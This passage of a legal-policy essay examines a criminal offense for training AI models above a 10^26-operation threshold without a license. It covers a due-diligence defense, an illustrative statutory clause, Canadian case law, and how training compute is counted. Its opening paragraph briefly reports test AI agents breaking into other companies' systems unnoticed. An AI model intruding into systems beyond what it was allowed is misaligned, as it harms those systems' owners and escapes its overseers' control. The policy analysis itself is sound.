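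A second argument is that knowledge is hard to prove, and sometimes nobody at the company has it. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions into other companies' systems that it had not noticed. Slabe says Anthropic had left the test environments unsealed "due to a misunderstanding." The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* criticizes OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover its agents' breach. A company that can miss an intrusion could also miss an error in a compute count. If prosecutors must prove knowledge, poor monitoring makes a company less likely to be convicted, unless it amounts to wilful blindness.

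Critics can reply that carelessness is a poor basis for a criminal conviction, since any engineer can misread a screen, and that a prosecutor's difficulties do not make a careless person more blameworthy. Recklessness, the standard reported for the 2026 bill, is a possible compromise, but it does not cover a company so badly organized that the warnings reached nobody. The critics have a good case against imprisoning the engineer, but a weaker one against fining a company that spent $140 million on a training run and never tested its counter.

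Unlike absolute liability or a knowledge requirement, strict liability with a due-diligence defense also rewards care, because the verdict depends on how careful the developer was.

The defense may lead developers to produce evidence of care instead of taking care. A company can buy a manual and a training course more easily than it can persuade engineers to halt an expensive run over a small discrepancy. Lawyers may also advise those engineers to write less candidly about problems, since any message could become evidence at trial. Courts also judge precautions only after they have failed, when it is easy to think of another check the developer should have carried out. Slabe's assurance that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about" seems too optimistic. How far the defense rewards real care will depend on whether courts examine what a company's staff did.

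Others object that AI regulation will hold back research. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF (2026), called the 2026 bill "a profound mistake" because better AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He was objecting to the bill's ban on advanced AI. A licensing system with a due-diligence defense would restrict much less, but it could still make developers too cautious. Suppose a company's counter may understate the true total by up to 10 percent of the displayed figure. The company can stay below 10^26 operations by stopping when the counter shows about 9 × 10^25. If it fears that a court will find it careless to rely on that counter, it may stop at 5 × 10^25.

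The company can avoid the problem by getting a license, so the effect on research depends largely on how quickly the agency processes applications. Few developers will abandon a project over a three-week wait, but a year's wait will hold back research whatever state of mind the prosecution has to prove.

The hardest objection to answer is that civil penalties would be enough. They usually require a lower standard of proof, leave nobody with a criminal record and avoid most of the constitutional problems with reverse burdens. AIDA also provided for civil penalties, whose purpose was to promote compliance "and not to punish," and it barred the government from pursuing the same act both as a civil violation and as a crime.

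Slabe argues that criminal law can do things that damages cannot. A conviction condemns the company publicly, and a court can restrict its models or put it on probation with a supervised compliance program. But he compares prosecution mainly with private lawsuits, and a licensing agency could do much of this without a trial. Under the 2026 bill, the department could order a developer to disconnect, change or disable a dangerous system. An agency cannot easily match the stigma of a conviction or the threat of prison for individuals.

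At the 2024 bill's maximum fine of $1 million a day, a developer fined for every day of a five-week run would pay $35 million, a quarter of the $140 million it might spend on computing. A rich developer might accept that cost, which is as much a reason to raise civil fines as to prosecute. A civil penalty is probably enough for a first careless overrun that the developer reports itself. The middle-category crime is more useful when the developer's carelessness was serious or repeated but a prosecutor cannot prove that anyone knew.

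### Defining the act and the accused

A legislature must decide whether to punish training or release. The 2024 bill covered only models accessible to users in the United States, so it would not have applied to a model its developer kept to itself. The July attack came from a system under internal testing. An offense based on training covers such models, and officials can investigate without waiting for a release.

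The statute also has to define which operations count. The 2024 bill defined a developer to include anyone who "trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes" a covered model. Pre-training is the long first stage, and fine-tuning is later training that adjusts the model for particular uses. A statute should add the stages together, or developers will divide one large run into several small ones.

The offense also needs a rule on whether failed runs count toward the threshold. Suppose a run crashes after 3 × 10^25 operations, and the developer discards the results and starts again. The second run finishes after 8 × 10^25. The developer has performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but only 8 × 10^25 of them trained the finished model. If the threshold is meant to measure how capable a model might be, the discarded operations should not count.

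The bills differ over who may change the threshold. Under the 2024 bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have recommended changes to Congress at least every two years. The 2025 bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress has to approve it. Wilkins reports that the 2026 bill would let the new secretary adjust the threshold as the technology advances. This is the quickest method, but also the most likely to change the rules for a developer in the middle of a training run. A fair statute would require several months' notice of a lower threshold and let developers finish runs they had already started, unless the agency had a specific reason to stop one.

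Two developers might each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to a single model and claim that neither had passed the threshold. AIDA's definition of a person included joint ventures and partnerships, which would have helped here. A simpler solution is to charge anyone who directs the training, alone or with others, and to count the total against each of them. A cloud company that only rents out its computers would not be directing the training.

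The basic offense should not cover employees, because it requires the accused to prove due diligence and an individual employee may have little control over the company's systems or records. Employees would still be liable for a separate offense of knowingly training a model without a license.

### Wording the defense

AIDA's defense required the accused to establish that "they exercised due diligence to prevent the commission of the offence." That wording fits a developer whose automatic stop failed better than one who relied on a faulty counter and saw nothing to prevent. Canadian courts recognize a reasonable mistake of fact as a form of due diligence, but courts elsewhere might not, so the statute should mention reasonable mistakes as well as efforts to prevent the offense.

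The British wording about "procedures" would be a poor choice for a licensing crime. It suits offenses in which a company failed to stop someone else's crime. In a licensing case the developer is charged with its own act, so a court should be able to consider everything the developer did, including a quick decision by one engineer that followed no written procedure.

The statute should also specify who has to prove the defense and to what standard. If it makes a developer guilty "unless it took reasonable care," courts could spend years deciding whether the prosecution has to disprove care. AIDA's "establish" is clearer, and "prove, on the balance of probabilities" is clearer still. A legislature worried that this burden would violate its constitution can instead require the accused only to produce evidence of care, but more defendants would be acquitted.

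Some developers will want a list of approved precautions that guarantees an acquittal. Such a list would make the law more predictable and give them less reason to stay far below the threshold. But a developer could then follow every item, ignore an obvious fault that the agency had not thought of, and still be acquitted. A safer compromise would be to treat compliance with the list as strong but not conclusive evidence of care.

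Mistakes about the law need separate treatment. A statute can refuse to excuse them and still protect a developer who asks the agency in advance what the law requires. The agency would have to answer within a fixed time, and a developer that disclosed the facts and followed the answer would have a defense even if the answer was wrong. A deadline seems practical, since the 2024 bill gave its office 90 days to review an entire model.

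It is harder to decide what should happen if the agency misses the deadline. Treating silence as permission would protect developers from a slow agency, but it could let a dangerous training run proceed because of a staffing delay. For models that a legislature considers risky enough to license, it would be better to keep the prohibition and let the developer ask a court to order the agency to decide.

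### Fines for carelessness and prison for knowledge

AIDA's formula of a fixed sum or a share of revenue, whichever is greater, works well against an established company. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3 percent is $600 million. But the formula sets the maximum too low for a young company that has raised a lot of money from investors and sells very little. If that company had $100 million in revenue, its maximum fine under section 30 would have been C$10 million, which is small compared with the cost of a $140 million training run. Adding a third alternative based on the developer's spending on computing would solve this.

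The offense should carry no minimum fine. Some developers will fall just short of proving they took all reasonable care, and a minimum like the 2025 bill's would punish them as harshly as developers that took none.

Prison should be reserved for a separate offense in which the prosecution must prove the accused knew that the training had passed or would pass the threshold, and knew that no license covered it. If the statute said only "knowingly," courts would have to decide which of those facts the word applied to, as they did for the drug law in *Ruan*. Because this offense would punish the training itself, a developer could not escape it by hiding from the agency, as it could under the 2024 bill.

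Slabe points out that Congress has already made a compliance failure a federal crime. A bank can be convicted of failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, and such a failure was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. But that crime requires a *willful* failure, so it is a better precedent for the knowing offense than for one based on carelessness.

Legislators could extend the prison offense to recklessness, as AIDA did for people who released harmful systems. That would cover an engineer who saw that the counter was probably wrong and let the run continue. But juries would then have to decide how much doubt about a measurement an engineer may tolerate, and a maximum of 20 years in prison seems far too high for that kind of misjudgment. The version below therefore limits prison to knowing violations and punishes recklessness with heavier fines on the developer.

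### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration. No legislature has proposed it, and drafters would have to adapt it to their own constitution and criminal procedure.

> **Training without a license**
>
> (1) A developer commits an offense if it trains an AI model with more than 10^26 operations and no license covers that training.
>
> (2) The total includes every operation that helped to shape the model, at every stage of training and in every location, whoever performed it.
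>
> (3) It is a defense for the developer to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it:
>
> (a) took all reasonable care to avoid training above the threshold without a license; or
>
> (b) believed, on reasonable grounds, in facts that would have made the training lawful.
>
> (4) A mistake about the meaning of this Act is not a defense, unless the developer disclosed all relevant facts to the agency and followed its written ruling. The agency must answer a request for a ruling within 30 days. A failure to answer does not permit training.
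>
> (5) The maximum penalty under subsection (1) is a fine equal to the greatest of $10 million, 3 percent of the developer's global revenue in its previous financial year, and twice the cost of the computing used in the training.
>
> (6) A person commits a separate offense by directing or carrying out training while knowing that it has passed or will pass the threshold and that no license covers it. The prosecution must prove that knowledge beyond reasonable doubt. The maximum penalty is five years in prison for an individual, and twice the fine in subsection (5) for an organization.
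>
> (7) "Developer" means a person or organization that directs the training of an AI model, alone or with others. It does not include an employee acting for an employer.

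## What courts count as due diligence

Under the illustrative clause, a developer that "took all reasonable care" is not guilty. A judge would have to decide what those words required for a particular training run, and no court has done that yet. But Canadian judges have applied nearly the same words since 1978 in cases about fuel pipes, fishing boats and building sites, and much of their reasoning would also apply to training runs.

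Under the test from *Sault Ste. Marie*, courts ask whether the accused had a proper system to prevent the offense and took reasonable steps to make it work. The accused does not have to prove that it did everything imaginable. What is reasonable depends on the offense, the industry and the circumstances, as Strantz notes in *Beyond R. v. Sault Ste. Marie*, so decided cases are a better guide than any definition.

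### Syncrude and the missing cannons

In *R. v. Syncrude Canada Ltd* (2010), Judge Tjosvold of the Provincial Court of Alberta convicted Syncrude, a large and experienced company, after about 1,600 birds died on its pond of mining waste. Syncrude extracted oil from tar sands and pumped the leftover water, sand and bitumen (a thick tar) into the pond, which was about the size of 640 football fields. Heavily oiled birds sank with the bitumen. The pond lay under two major migration routes and thawed before the natural lakes around it because the waste was warm. In a cold spring, it could be the only open water for tired birds to land on.

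Syncrude had known of the danger for decades and used scarecrows and noisy propane cannons to keep birds away. On April 28, 2008, it had no cannons around the pond. It blamed a storm the week before, which had left 37 centimeters of snow and blocked its crews.

Syncrude's written system required crews to switch on the deterrents from April 1, depending on the weather and the birds, and to place cannons no more than 240 meters apart. But the team's leader said there was no formal schedule, and Syncrude did not own enough cannons for that spacing. The team had shrunk from 13 people in the late 1990s to eight. In 2008 its managers chose April 14 as the starting date, but most of the team arrived two or three days late and had one truck instead of the usual four. On April 17 a supervisor told colleagues by email that someone would put out "a few cannons" that day and the rest the following week,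 but it snowed before this was done.

Judge Tjosvold accepted that the storm was rare, since only one April in the previous 65 years had more snow. But bad weather in April was common, and Syncrude should have foreseen that it might coincide with frozen lakes and the birds' arrival. Two neighboring companies had started putting out their deterrents by early April. Syncrude's managers had thought the smaller team was good enough because they had recorded only about one dead bird a month in earlier springs, but nobody had been counting properly.

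The judge also thought the birds would probably have died even with deterrents in place. The defense still failed, because Syncrude had to prove that it took reasonable care, whether or not that care would have saved the birds. On this reasoning, a developer that never tested its compute counter could not escape conviction just by showing that the usual tests would have missed the fault.

Alberta's approval of the mine did not help Syncrude either. The judge said that officials knew too little about the company's daily operations to decide for it what care was reasonable, and that its own leaders would have had to decide this even if officials had known more.

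A second accident of the same kind does not prove that a company was careless again. The court sentenced Syncrude to pay $3 million (vLex, *Syncrude*). Less than a week later, more than 300 birds reportedly landed on one of the company's ponds (Mondaq, *Syncrude $3 Million Creative Sentence*). The law firm Bennett Jones, in *R. v. Syncrude Canada Ltd* (2010), thought Syncrude might be able to use the due-diligence defense this time.

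### The factors

In 1981, a Yukon court listed five factors for assessing due diligence, and in 1992 an Ontario court listed fourteen in *R. v. Commander Business Furniture*. Judge Tjosvold used the Ontario list. The factors most relevant to an AI developer are the foreseeability of the event, the gravity of the harm, the available alternatives, their cost, industry practice, the accused's control over the work, the skill expected of it, and its response to warnings. Judges do not score these factors, but they generally expect more care as the harm becomes more serious or more likely.

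The gravity of the potential harm is a hard factor to apply to unlicensed training, because a model slightly above the threshold may harm nobody. Syncrude could make a similar argument, since the judge doubted that the deaths would significantly affect duck populations. But he reasoned that regulatory laws are also concerned with the harm that would follow if everyone behaved as the accused did. A prosecutor could make the same point about developers that cross a compute threshold without noticing.

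Courts compare what the accused did with the alternatives available to it. An accused that says a precaution was too expensive needs evidence, and Judge Tjosvold had heard none that earlier deployment was unaffordable. A developer that spent $140 million on a run would find it hard to argue that it could not afford to test its counter.

The skill courts expect depends on what the accused chose to do. The leader of Syncrude's bird team had no training in managing wildlife, and the judge held that a company creating such a risk should have or obtain the necessary expertise. Ronda Vanderhoek's chapter in *Environment in the Courtroom*, edited by Allan Ingelson, describes *R. v. Gould*, in which an experienced lobster fisher measured his catch with a gauge that nobody had checked against the fisheries department's gauges. Some of the lobsters were undersized, and the court rejected his defense.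 A developer that relied on an unchecked compute counter would be in much the same position.

A sincere belief that precautions were adequate does not establish due diligence. In a workplace safety case involving Grant Forest Products, a supervisor testified that he believed his precautions had removed the danger of a fall, but the judge held that his belief was not enough, according to The Safety Mag.

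### When the cause was unforeseeable

*R. v. MacMillan Bloedel* (2002) is the best-known case in which the defense succeeded. Fuel leaked from underground pipes at the company's site into water used by fish. The trial judge convicted the company because he thought it had been unreasonable to believe that the pipes were sound. But microbes, not ordinary corrosion, had damaged the pipes, and the British Columbia Court of Appeal ruled for the company because nobody could reasonably have foreseen that process. The court considered whether the company could have foreseen the leak that led to the charge, and did not require it to foresee every way in which fuel might pollute a river.

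Two years earlier, the same court had been much stricter in *R. v. Imperial Oil*. A gasoline additive caused a refinery's waste water to fail a toxicity test. The supplier's safety sheet did not warn that the additive could harm fish, and no published research had shown that it did. Imperial Oil tested its waste water more often than its permit required, but the majority still convicted the company because testing the additive was simple and a business of that size had access to plenty of experts. Justice Newbury dissented, accusing her colleagues of "applying a standard of perfection."

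The two decisions are hard to reconcile completely, but one possible distinction is that Imperial Oil knew the additive was in its waste water and could easily have tested it, while MacMillan Bloedel had no reason to suspect microbes. A developer that moves a training run to a new type of chip without checking whether its counter can read that chip would look like Imperial Oil. A developer whose well-tested counter fails because of a defect that no reasonable check would have found would look more like MacMillan Bloedel.

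A 2019 case is even closer to that of a faulty counter. The *Marathassa*, a new ship, leaked fuel oil into English Bay, off Vancouver. The shipbuilder had installed some alarm sensors badly, and debris had lodged in a valve where the crew could not see it. The crew had tested the alarms regularly, and the shipbuilder worked under outside audits and detailed international rules. The court acquitted the ship on both branches of the defense. Regular testing had made it reasonable to trust the equipment.

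In *R. v. Petro-Canada* (2003), Ontario's Court of Appeal held that the due-diligence defense does not require an accused to prove the exact cause of a failure, as Mondaq's *Courts Give Further Direction on Due Diligence* explains. A pipe had failed and spilled gasoline, and the company pointed to its systems for preventing and detecting such failures. A developer could therefore be acquitted even if nobody ever discovered why its count was wrong, though it would be harder to show that its precautions addressed the problem.

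### Care directed at the charged event

AI developers may well miss the rule that due diligence means taking care to prevent the specific offense charged. Much of what they call safety work concerns what a trained model can do, and a company can do that work well without checking whether it has a license for the training run.

The University of British Columbia made a similar mistake. In 2014 a contractor repairing the refrigeration system at the university's ice arena drained an ammonia solution into a storm sewer, and investigators found about 70 dead fish in a creek downstream. The university had sound policies on ammonia, which can kill people who breathe it, but the policies at the arena did not cover the possibility that ammonia might enter the storm sewers. The court convicted the university of permitting the pollution.

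Good conduct after the offense does not make up for a lack of care before it either. Vanderhoek also recounts the case of Boyd, a crab fisher who set his traps so close to a closed fishing area that they drifted into it. He reported the problem to the authorities the next day. A trial judge acquitted him because he had been so forthright, but an appeal court convicted him because he had been careless when he set the traps. The court refused to excuse him under "some broader notion of acting reasonably."

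Complying with a different law may not establish due diligence. In *R. v. Gemtec*, engineering consultants planned the closure of a city landfill in New Brunswick, and their plan let polluted water run into a river. They argued that the court should judge their work in light of the province's requirements. The court looked only for steps to avoid the pollution that federal law prohibited, and found none. Similarly, a developer charged with unlicensed training could not defend itself by proving that it had filed every safety report required by California.

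Some general controls both protect a developer's models and create a chance to check its license. One example is preventing engineers from starting large jobs without written approval. The developer would have to show that someone actually checked the license when approving the job. The rest of its safety record would matter mainly at sentencing.

A developer with a license must also check what the license covers. In *Yukon v. Leduc* (2014), a man with a burning permit set fires outside the places it designated because he thought it covered the whole site. The trial judge acquitted him for a reasonable mistake of fact. The Supreme Court of Yukon held that this was wrong because he knew exactly where he was burning. A developer that treated a license for one model as permission to train its successor would probably lose for the same reason.

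### Control over the work

The Greater Sudbury case, in which a contractor's road grader killed a pedestrian, shows how a client's limited control over the work can support a due-diligence defense. The city conceded that a fence should have separated the public from the roadworks. In 2023 the Supreme Court judges whose view prevailed held that the city was an employer under the safety statute even if it did not control the work. But they held that its lack of control was relevant to the defense, because a court can expect an accused to take only the precautions within the accused's power.

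In 2024 Ontario's Superior Court held that the city had proved due diligence. The city had little control over the site and less expertise than the contractor. It had looked into the contractor's ability to do the work before hiring it, and had monitored the work afterwards.

The University of British Columbia also relied on an expert contractor, but it lost. The arena's chief engineer was present during the repair, told the contractor not to use an indoor drain and allowed it to use the storm sewer. He had no training in what could safely go into storm sewers. Once he had made that decision, the university could hardly claim that disposal was the contractor's responsibility.

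An AI developer that rents computing power would fall between the two. It may be unable to inspect the cloud company's meters, so a court could accept as due diligence that it chose the supplier carefully and regularly compared the supplier's figures with its own. But the developer decides whether the run continues, and it would be responsible for that decision itself.

Control also matters when prosecutors charge individual directors. In *R. v. Bata Industries* (1992), liquid waste from a shoe manufacturer leaked into the ground, and Ontario charged the company and three of its directors. *The Decline and Fall of the Due Diligence Defence?* (Keen, Manhas and Bouhid) reports that the judge asked whether the board had established a system to prevent pollution, and whether each director had made sure that officers reported back on how it was working and promptly told the board about serious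 breaches. Directors could reasonably rely on reports from officers and consultants, but they had to react "immediately and personally" when they learned that the system had failed.

The judge convicted the company and two of the directors. One ran the plant and had rejected a quote for removing the waste as too high. The other, the company's president, knew about the problem but was slow to act. The judge acquitted the chairman, Thomas Bata, who rarely visited the plant, had put an experienced manager in charge, and had responded to environmental problems when told about them.

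Under the illustrative AI clause, only the developer can be guilty of a careless overrun, but a legislature could also make directors personally liable. British Columbia's Court of Appeal considered such a law in 2026, in the case of the mine executive Mossman. According to Mondaq's *Officer and Director Liability for Environmental Offences Confirmed on Appeal*, a director's liability under that law depends on whether the director had control and took reasonable steps, and the prosecution need not prove that the director knew of the offense.

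### The complaint about hindsight

Keen and colleagues argue that the defense is becoming very hard to use. Courts say they do not require perfection, but after an accident a judge can nearly always think of one more precaution. If courts treat the accident itself as proof of carelessness, strict liability becomes absolute liability.

One of the main examples is a case against the aluminum company Rio Tinto. In 2011 the electricity utility BC Hydro needed to make an urgent repair to prevent a possible blackout across much of British Columbia. Rio Tinto had to reduce the output of its hydroelectric station, which lowered the river downstream by 40 centimeters in half an hour and stranded young salmon. The company had timed the reduction to protect the eggs of an endangered fish, and an official had told it to "do what you have to do." The judge still convicted it because he thought it could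 have given more thought to doing the work at night or to placing people along the river to rescue fish. There was evidence that working at night would have made the emergency work riskier and that arranging a fish rescue took weeks.

Keen and colleagues also worry about a remark in Mossman's 2023 trial. His mine's laboratory had stopped testing waste water because nobody had paid the bill. The judge accepted that Mossman did not know, but still criticized the lack of a "fool proof system" for monitoring. An AI company could have a similar lapse if it forgot to renew the contract for an outside check on its compute records. But Mossman was not relying purely on due diligence, so the remark is weak evidence of a new standard for the defense.

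The critics have a professional interest in the question, since two are partners in a firm that advises businesses and the third is a lawyer at Rio Tinto. They may still be right, and the Rio Tinto conviction does look harsh. But the judge said the company had made no effort to protect the salmon, although it had thought carefully about the other fish.

The complaint is much less persuasive against *Syncrude*. The judge said that he had to assess the company on the information it had at the time. That information included an earlier date in the company's own instructions and employees' sightings of birds on the pond. Higher courts can also correct decisions that rely on hindsight. In a logging case described by the law firm Harper Grey, a tribunal rejected a company's defense because its subcontractor's breach was foreseeable and greater effort could have prevented it. The British Columbia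 Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test and that the tribunal should have applied the two branches of the defense.

It is difficult to tell from reported cases whether courts have really become stricter. Prosecutors may never charge the most careful companies, and many careless ones plead guilty, so the cases that reach a judgment are a poor sample of both groups.

Keen and colleagues' warning about incentives is more convincing. They find that courts rely less on hindsight when an accused pleads a mistake of fact. A company might then decide it is safer not to investigate a risk, so it can later call the risk unforeseeable. For an AI developer, that could mean leaving a known weakness in its counter out of the written record. Courts can discourage this by treating a failure to investigate as carelessness, and by giving credit to a developer that found a problem, wrote down its options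 and made a sensible choice that turned out badly.

### Industry practice among a few firms

Courts usually compare the accused with others in its industry. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they have not done so for long, so an AI developer might argue that there is no established practice to compare it with.

*Syncrude* suggests that this argument would have little success. Judge Tjosvold found no real industry standard for keeping birds off waste ponds and had evidence about only two other operators, but he still used their methods as examples of what Syncrude could have done. He also treated an expert's description of a minimum reasonable system as evidence of reasonable alternatives, though he did not make her advice compulsory. If even one rival uses a better method, a developer may have to explain why it did not do the same.

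The comparison works only if the developer knew about the better method or could have found out about it. Oil companies shared information about birds through a joint committee that included government officials. AI companies compete fiercely and may treat the details of their training runs as secrets, so a court should hesitate to blame one company for not using a method that another kept secret. A licensing agency could reduce the problem by publishing good methods without naming the companies that use them.

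Following common practice is not a complete defense either, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American civil case, a court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs had them. Shared carelessness is a greater risk in a small industry, where three or four companies could adopt the same weak check and each cite the others in its defense. In *Bata*, the judge expected directors to know the standards of other industries with similar risks. To judge how a company counts compute, a court might look at how electricity companies test their meters or how banks reconcile their accounts.

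The legislature can also define part of what counts as due diligence. Canada's herring rules allow a small proportion of undersized fish, measured from at least four samples of 50 fish. A court treated those rules as a statutory form of due diligence. An AI licensing agency could likewise prescribe a method for counting operations, which would give a young industry a standard to follow.

| Factor | Question for an AI developer | Case that illustrates it |
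|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Could we have foreseen that this run might pass the threshold without a license, given what we knew at the time? | *MacMillan Bloedel* |
| Gravity of harm | What could happen if every developer were as careful as we were about the threshold? | *Syncrude* |
| Alternatives | Which other checks did we consider, and why did we reject them? | Rio Tinto |
| Cost | What evidence do we have that a further check would have cost too much? | *Syncrude* |
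| Industry practice | What do other developers do, and how do older industries measure things accurately? | *Syncrude* and *Bata* |
| Control | Which parts of the run could we stop or inspect, and how did we choose and supervise the suppliers that controlled the rest? | Greater Sudbury |
| Skill | Did the people in charge of the count know how it could go wrong, and had anyone checked their tools? | *Gould* |
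| Response to warnings | Who first saw a sign of trouble, whom did they tell, and how long did the run continue? | *Bata* |

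## Showing that training compute was tracked

A developer that claims it passed the compute threshold by mistake will have to explain to the court how it got the figure wrong. Most of the evidence will come from its own records. Today's compute thresholds rely entirely on developers' self-reporting, according to *FLOP around and find out*. None of the regimes discussed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) has an independent technical way to check the reported figures.

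The most detailed official advice on counting is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Union's AI Act does not require a license to train a model. It requires developers who put general-purpose models on the EU market to notify the Commission once training passes 10^25 operations, or once they know that it will. The guidelines are not binding, but they will guide enforcement, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 did not suspend or defer these duties, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). (Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to July 18, 2026, but this is probably a slip for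 the same day in 2025.)

### Counting from the model and from the chips

A developer can calculate training compute from the model or from the hardware. The model-based count uses the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens, which are the short pieces of text it learns from:

> operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more.

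The hardware-based count ignores the model and asks how much arithmetic the chips did:

> operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip could do each second in theory. Utilization is the share of that speed it actually achieved.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The model-based count is

> 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9.0 × 10^25

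which is a tenth below the threshold. The developer uses 50,000 chips for 60 days at 40 percent utilization. Each has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, the figure that the European Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the hardware-based count is

> 50,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 1.03 × 10^26

On this count, the chips perform about 1.71 × 10^24 operations a day and the run passes 10^26 operations after about 58.5 days, but on the model-based count the run never passes 10^26.

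### Why the two counts disagree

The hardware-based count is about 14 percent higher, but a small error in one input could account for the whole difference. The counts would match if the true utilization were 35 percent instead of 40, or if the developer had counted as training time a little over a week when the chips were idle.

Another possible cause is recomputation. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again when needed, which repeats work on the chips without training the model any further. The European Commission leaves these repeated operations out of the total, as does the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. If recomputation explains the whole gap, the correct total is 9.0 × 10^25 and the developer stayed below the threshold.

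But the token count could also be wrong. If the training software failed to record about 4.2 trillion tokens, the higher figure is right. The developer can see from the 14 percent gap that something needs explaining, but not which figure is correct.

Some mistakes are much larger. One model in the European Commission's worked examples was trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, so the correct figure for the formula was about 10 trillion. An engineer who entered the size of the data set instead would have undercounted by a factor of 164.

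Using the wrong number of parameters can instead make the compute count too high. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which is why the worked run specifies *active* parameters. If the model had 2 trillion parameters in total and an engineer used that number, the count would be four times too high. The Commission's formula uses total parameters, but the Commission offers it only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to relate tokens to one another, which grows as the model reads longer passages at once.

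In the hardware-based count, utilization is the easiest input to get wrong. The "utilization" on many monitoring screens is the share of time a chip was busy, and a chip can be busy all day at 40 percent of its peak speed. An engineer who put 100 percent into the formula for the worked run would get 2.6 × 10^26. Peak speed also depends on numerical precision. An H100 can work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count operations equally at any precision. A developer that switches to 8-bit training but leaves the old peak speed in its spreadsheet could miss half the operations.

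The Frontier Model Forum considers the model-based count more precise and often preferable, and suggests that companies may use the hardware-based one for a first assessment. That is sensible advice for a company that has to choose, but a careful developer would do both calculations, because each takes little work and they depend on different records. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists agreement between the two methods as one possible way to verify a declared total.

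### Leaving a margin

The European Commission accepts any estimation method if, in the developer's best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The developer must also document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty.

If the true total could be 30 percent above the estimate, it could reach 10^26 when the estimate is only

> 10^26 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^25

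A developer that used this margin for the licensing crime would apply for a license once its estimate passed 7.7 × 10^25. In the worked run, the model-based estimate was 9.0 × 10^25 before training began, so the true total could have been as high as 1.17 × 10^26, and the developer should have applied before starting the run.

Waiting for the hardware-based count to reach 7.7 × 10^25 would have been risky. The count would have reached that level on day 45, leaving 13.5 days before the run crossed 10^26. If the agency took three weeks to grant a license, the developer would have had to stop.

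The Commission does not use the 30 percent as a safety margin in this way. Its guidelines require a developer to notify it if the estimate itself meets the threshold, and otherwise to monitor its compute closely. A 30 percent tolerance is reasonable for a notice to a regulator, but it would be a poor excuse for a developer charged with a crime, because the developer would be admitting it knew its figure could be wrong by that much.

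A developer with better measurements can use a smaller margin. If it has checked its meters against earlier runs and found them accurate to within 5 percent, it could reasonably train up to about 9.5 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum would let developers ignore minor calculations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. Ignoring them is harmless at 5 × 10^25, but a developer at 9.8 × 10^25 needs to count them.

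### What goes into the total

The accuracy of both counts depends on which work they include. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that when European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Developers now use much more compute for later stages and for generating data, and this compute often goes uncounted.

The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and in particular anything that directly changes its parameters. It applies the rule like this:

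| Work | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data (training data written by an AI model) that the public cannot access | Yes, including samples the developer throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Training models whose parameters the developer combines or builds on | Yes |
| Training a larger "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from | No |
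| Training a separate model that scores the main model's answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only teach the engineers something | No |

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful answers more likely. The compute used for those adjustments clearly counts. The guidelines do not deal separately with the attempts, but the attempts look very much like private synthetic data, so it is safer to count the compute used for all of them, including the failures.

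These later stages can decide whether a developer needs a license. Suppose a second developer pre-trains a model of the same size on the same number of tokens, but also uses synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The developer generates the synthetic data with an earlier model that has 500 billion active parameters. Generating data takes only a forward pass, so the multiplier is 2 instead of 6.

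| Stage | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 4 trillion tokens of synthetic data and keeping the best | 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training on 30 trillion tokens, including the synthetic data it kept | 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Writing 3 trillion tokens of attempts during reinforcement learning | 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12) | 3.0 × 10^24 |
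| Learning from half of those attempts | 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^12) | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.015 × 10^26 |

This developer's pre-training compute is a tenth below the threshold, and the other stages bring the total above it. If a different team runs each stage and nobody adds up the compute, every team could truthfully report a number below 10^26.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, is the most awkward case. A company could spend 3 × 10^26 operations on a licensed teacher and then train a capable smaller model with 10^24. The Commission would not count the teacher's training towards the smaller model's total, though it would count the compute used to generate private training data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation among the ways to get around compute thresholds. Excluding the teacher still seems the better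 rule for a criminal offense, because counting it would cover almost every small model distilled from a frontier model, and the developer might have no idea how much compute a rival had used on the teacher. The illustrative clause counts every operation that "helped to shape the model," which could include the teacher's training, so a legislature should state in the text whether that training counts.

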